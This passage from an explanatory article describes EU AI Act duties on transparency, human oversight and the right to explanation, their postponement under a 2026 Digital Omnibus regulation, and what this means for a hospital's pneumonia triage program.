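- *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on the system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the role the AI played in the decision.

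The Act's approach is close to the paradox that Ferrario and Loi describe. In a 2020 policy paper that Langenbucher quotes, the European Commission called for an "ecosystem of trust" that would give citizens the confidence to take up AI, while Article 14 is meant to keep overseers from relying on AI too readily. But Article 14 can only require that people be able to oversee a system, so it can't ensure that a tired doctor will question a recommendation.

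Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR right to information about automated decisions | Applies |
| Article 86, explanation to the person affected | Formally applies since 2 August 2026 |
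| Articles 13 and 14, for listed high-risk uses such as credit scoring | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028 |

Article 86 may have little effect at present. It covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Under the amended transitional rules, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For now, someone with an unexpectedly low credit score would probably do better to rely on the GDPR.

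Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the European Union has clarified that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A hospital could meet this duty with a training course even if some of its doctors never look at an AI system's explanations.

If the pneumonia program counts as a high-risk medical device, Articles 13 and 14 will apply to it from August 2028 at the latest, unless the transitional rules exempt it. The oversight that Article 14 is meant to enable matters more to the asthmatic patient than a right to contest the decision. People usually contest decisions they dislike, but a patient wrongly sent home may be glad to go, and so depends on someone else to question the recommendation.
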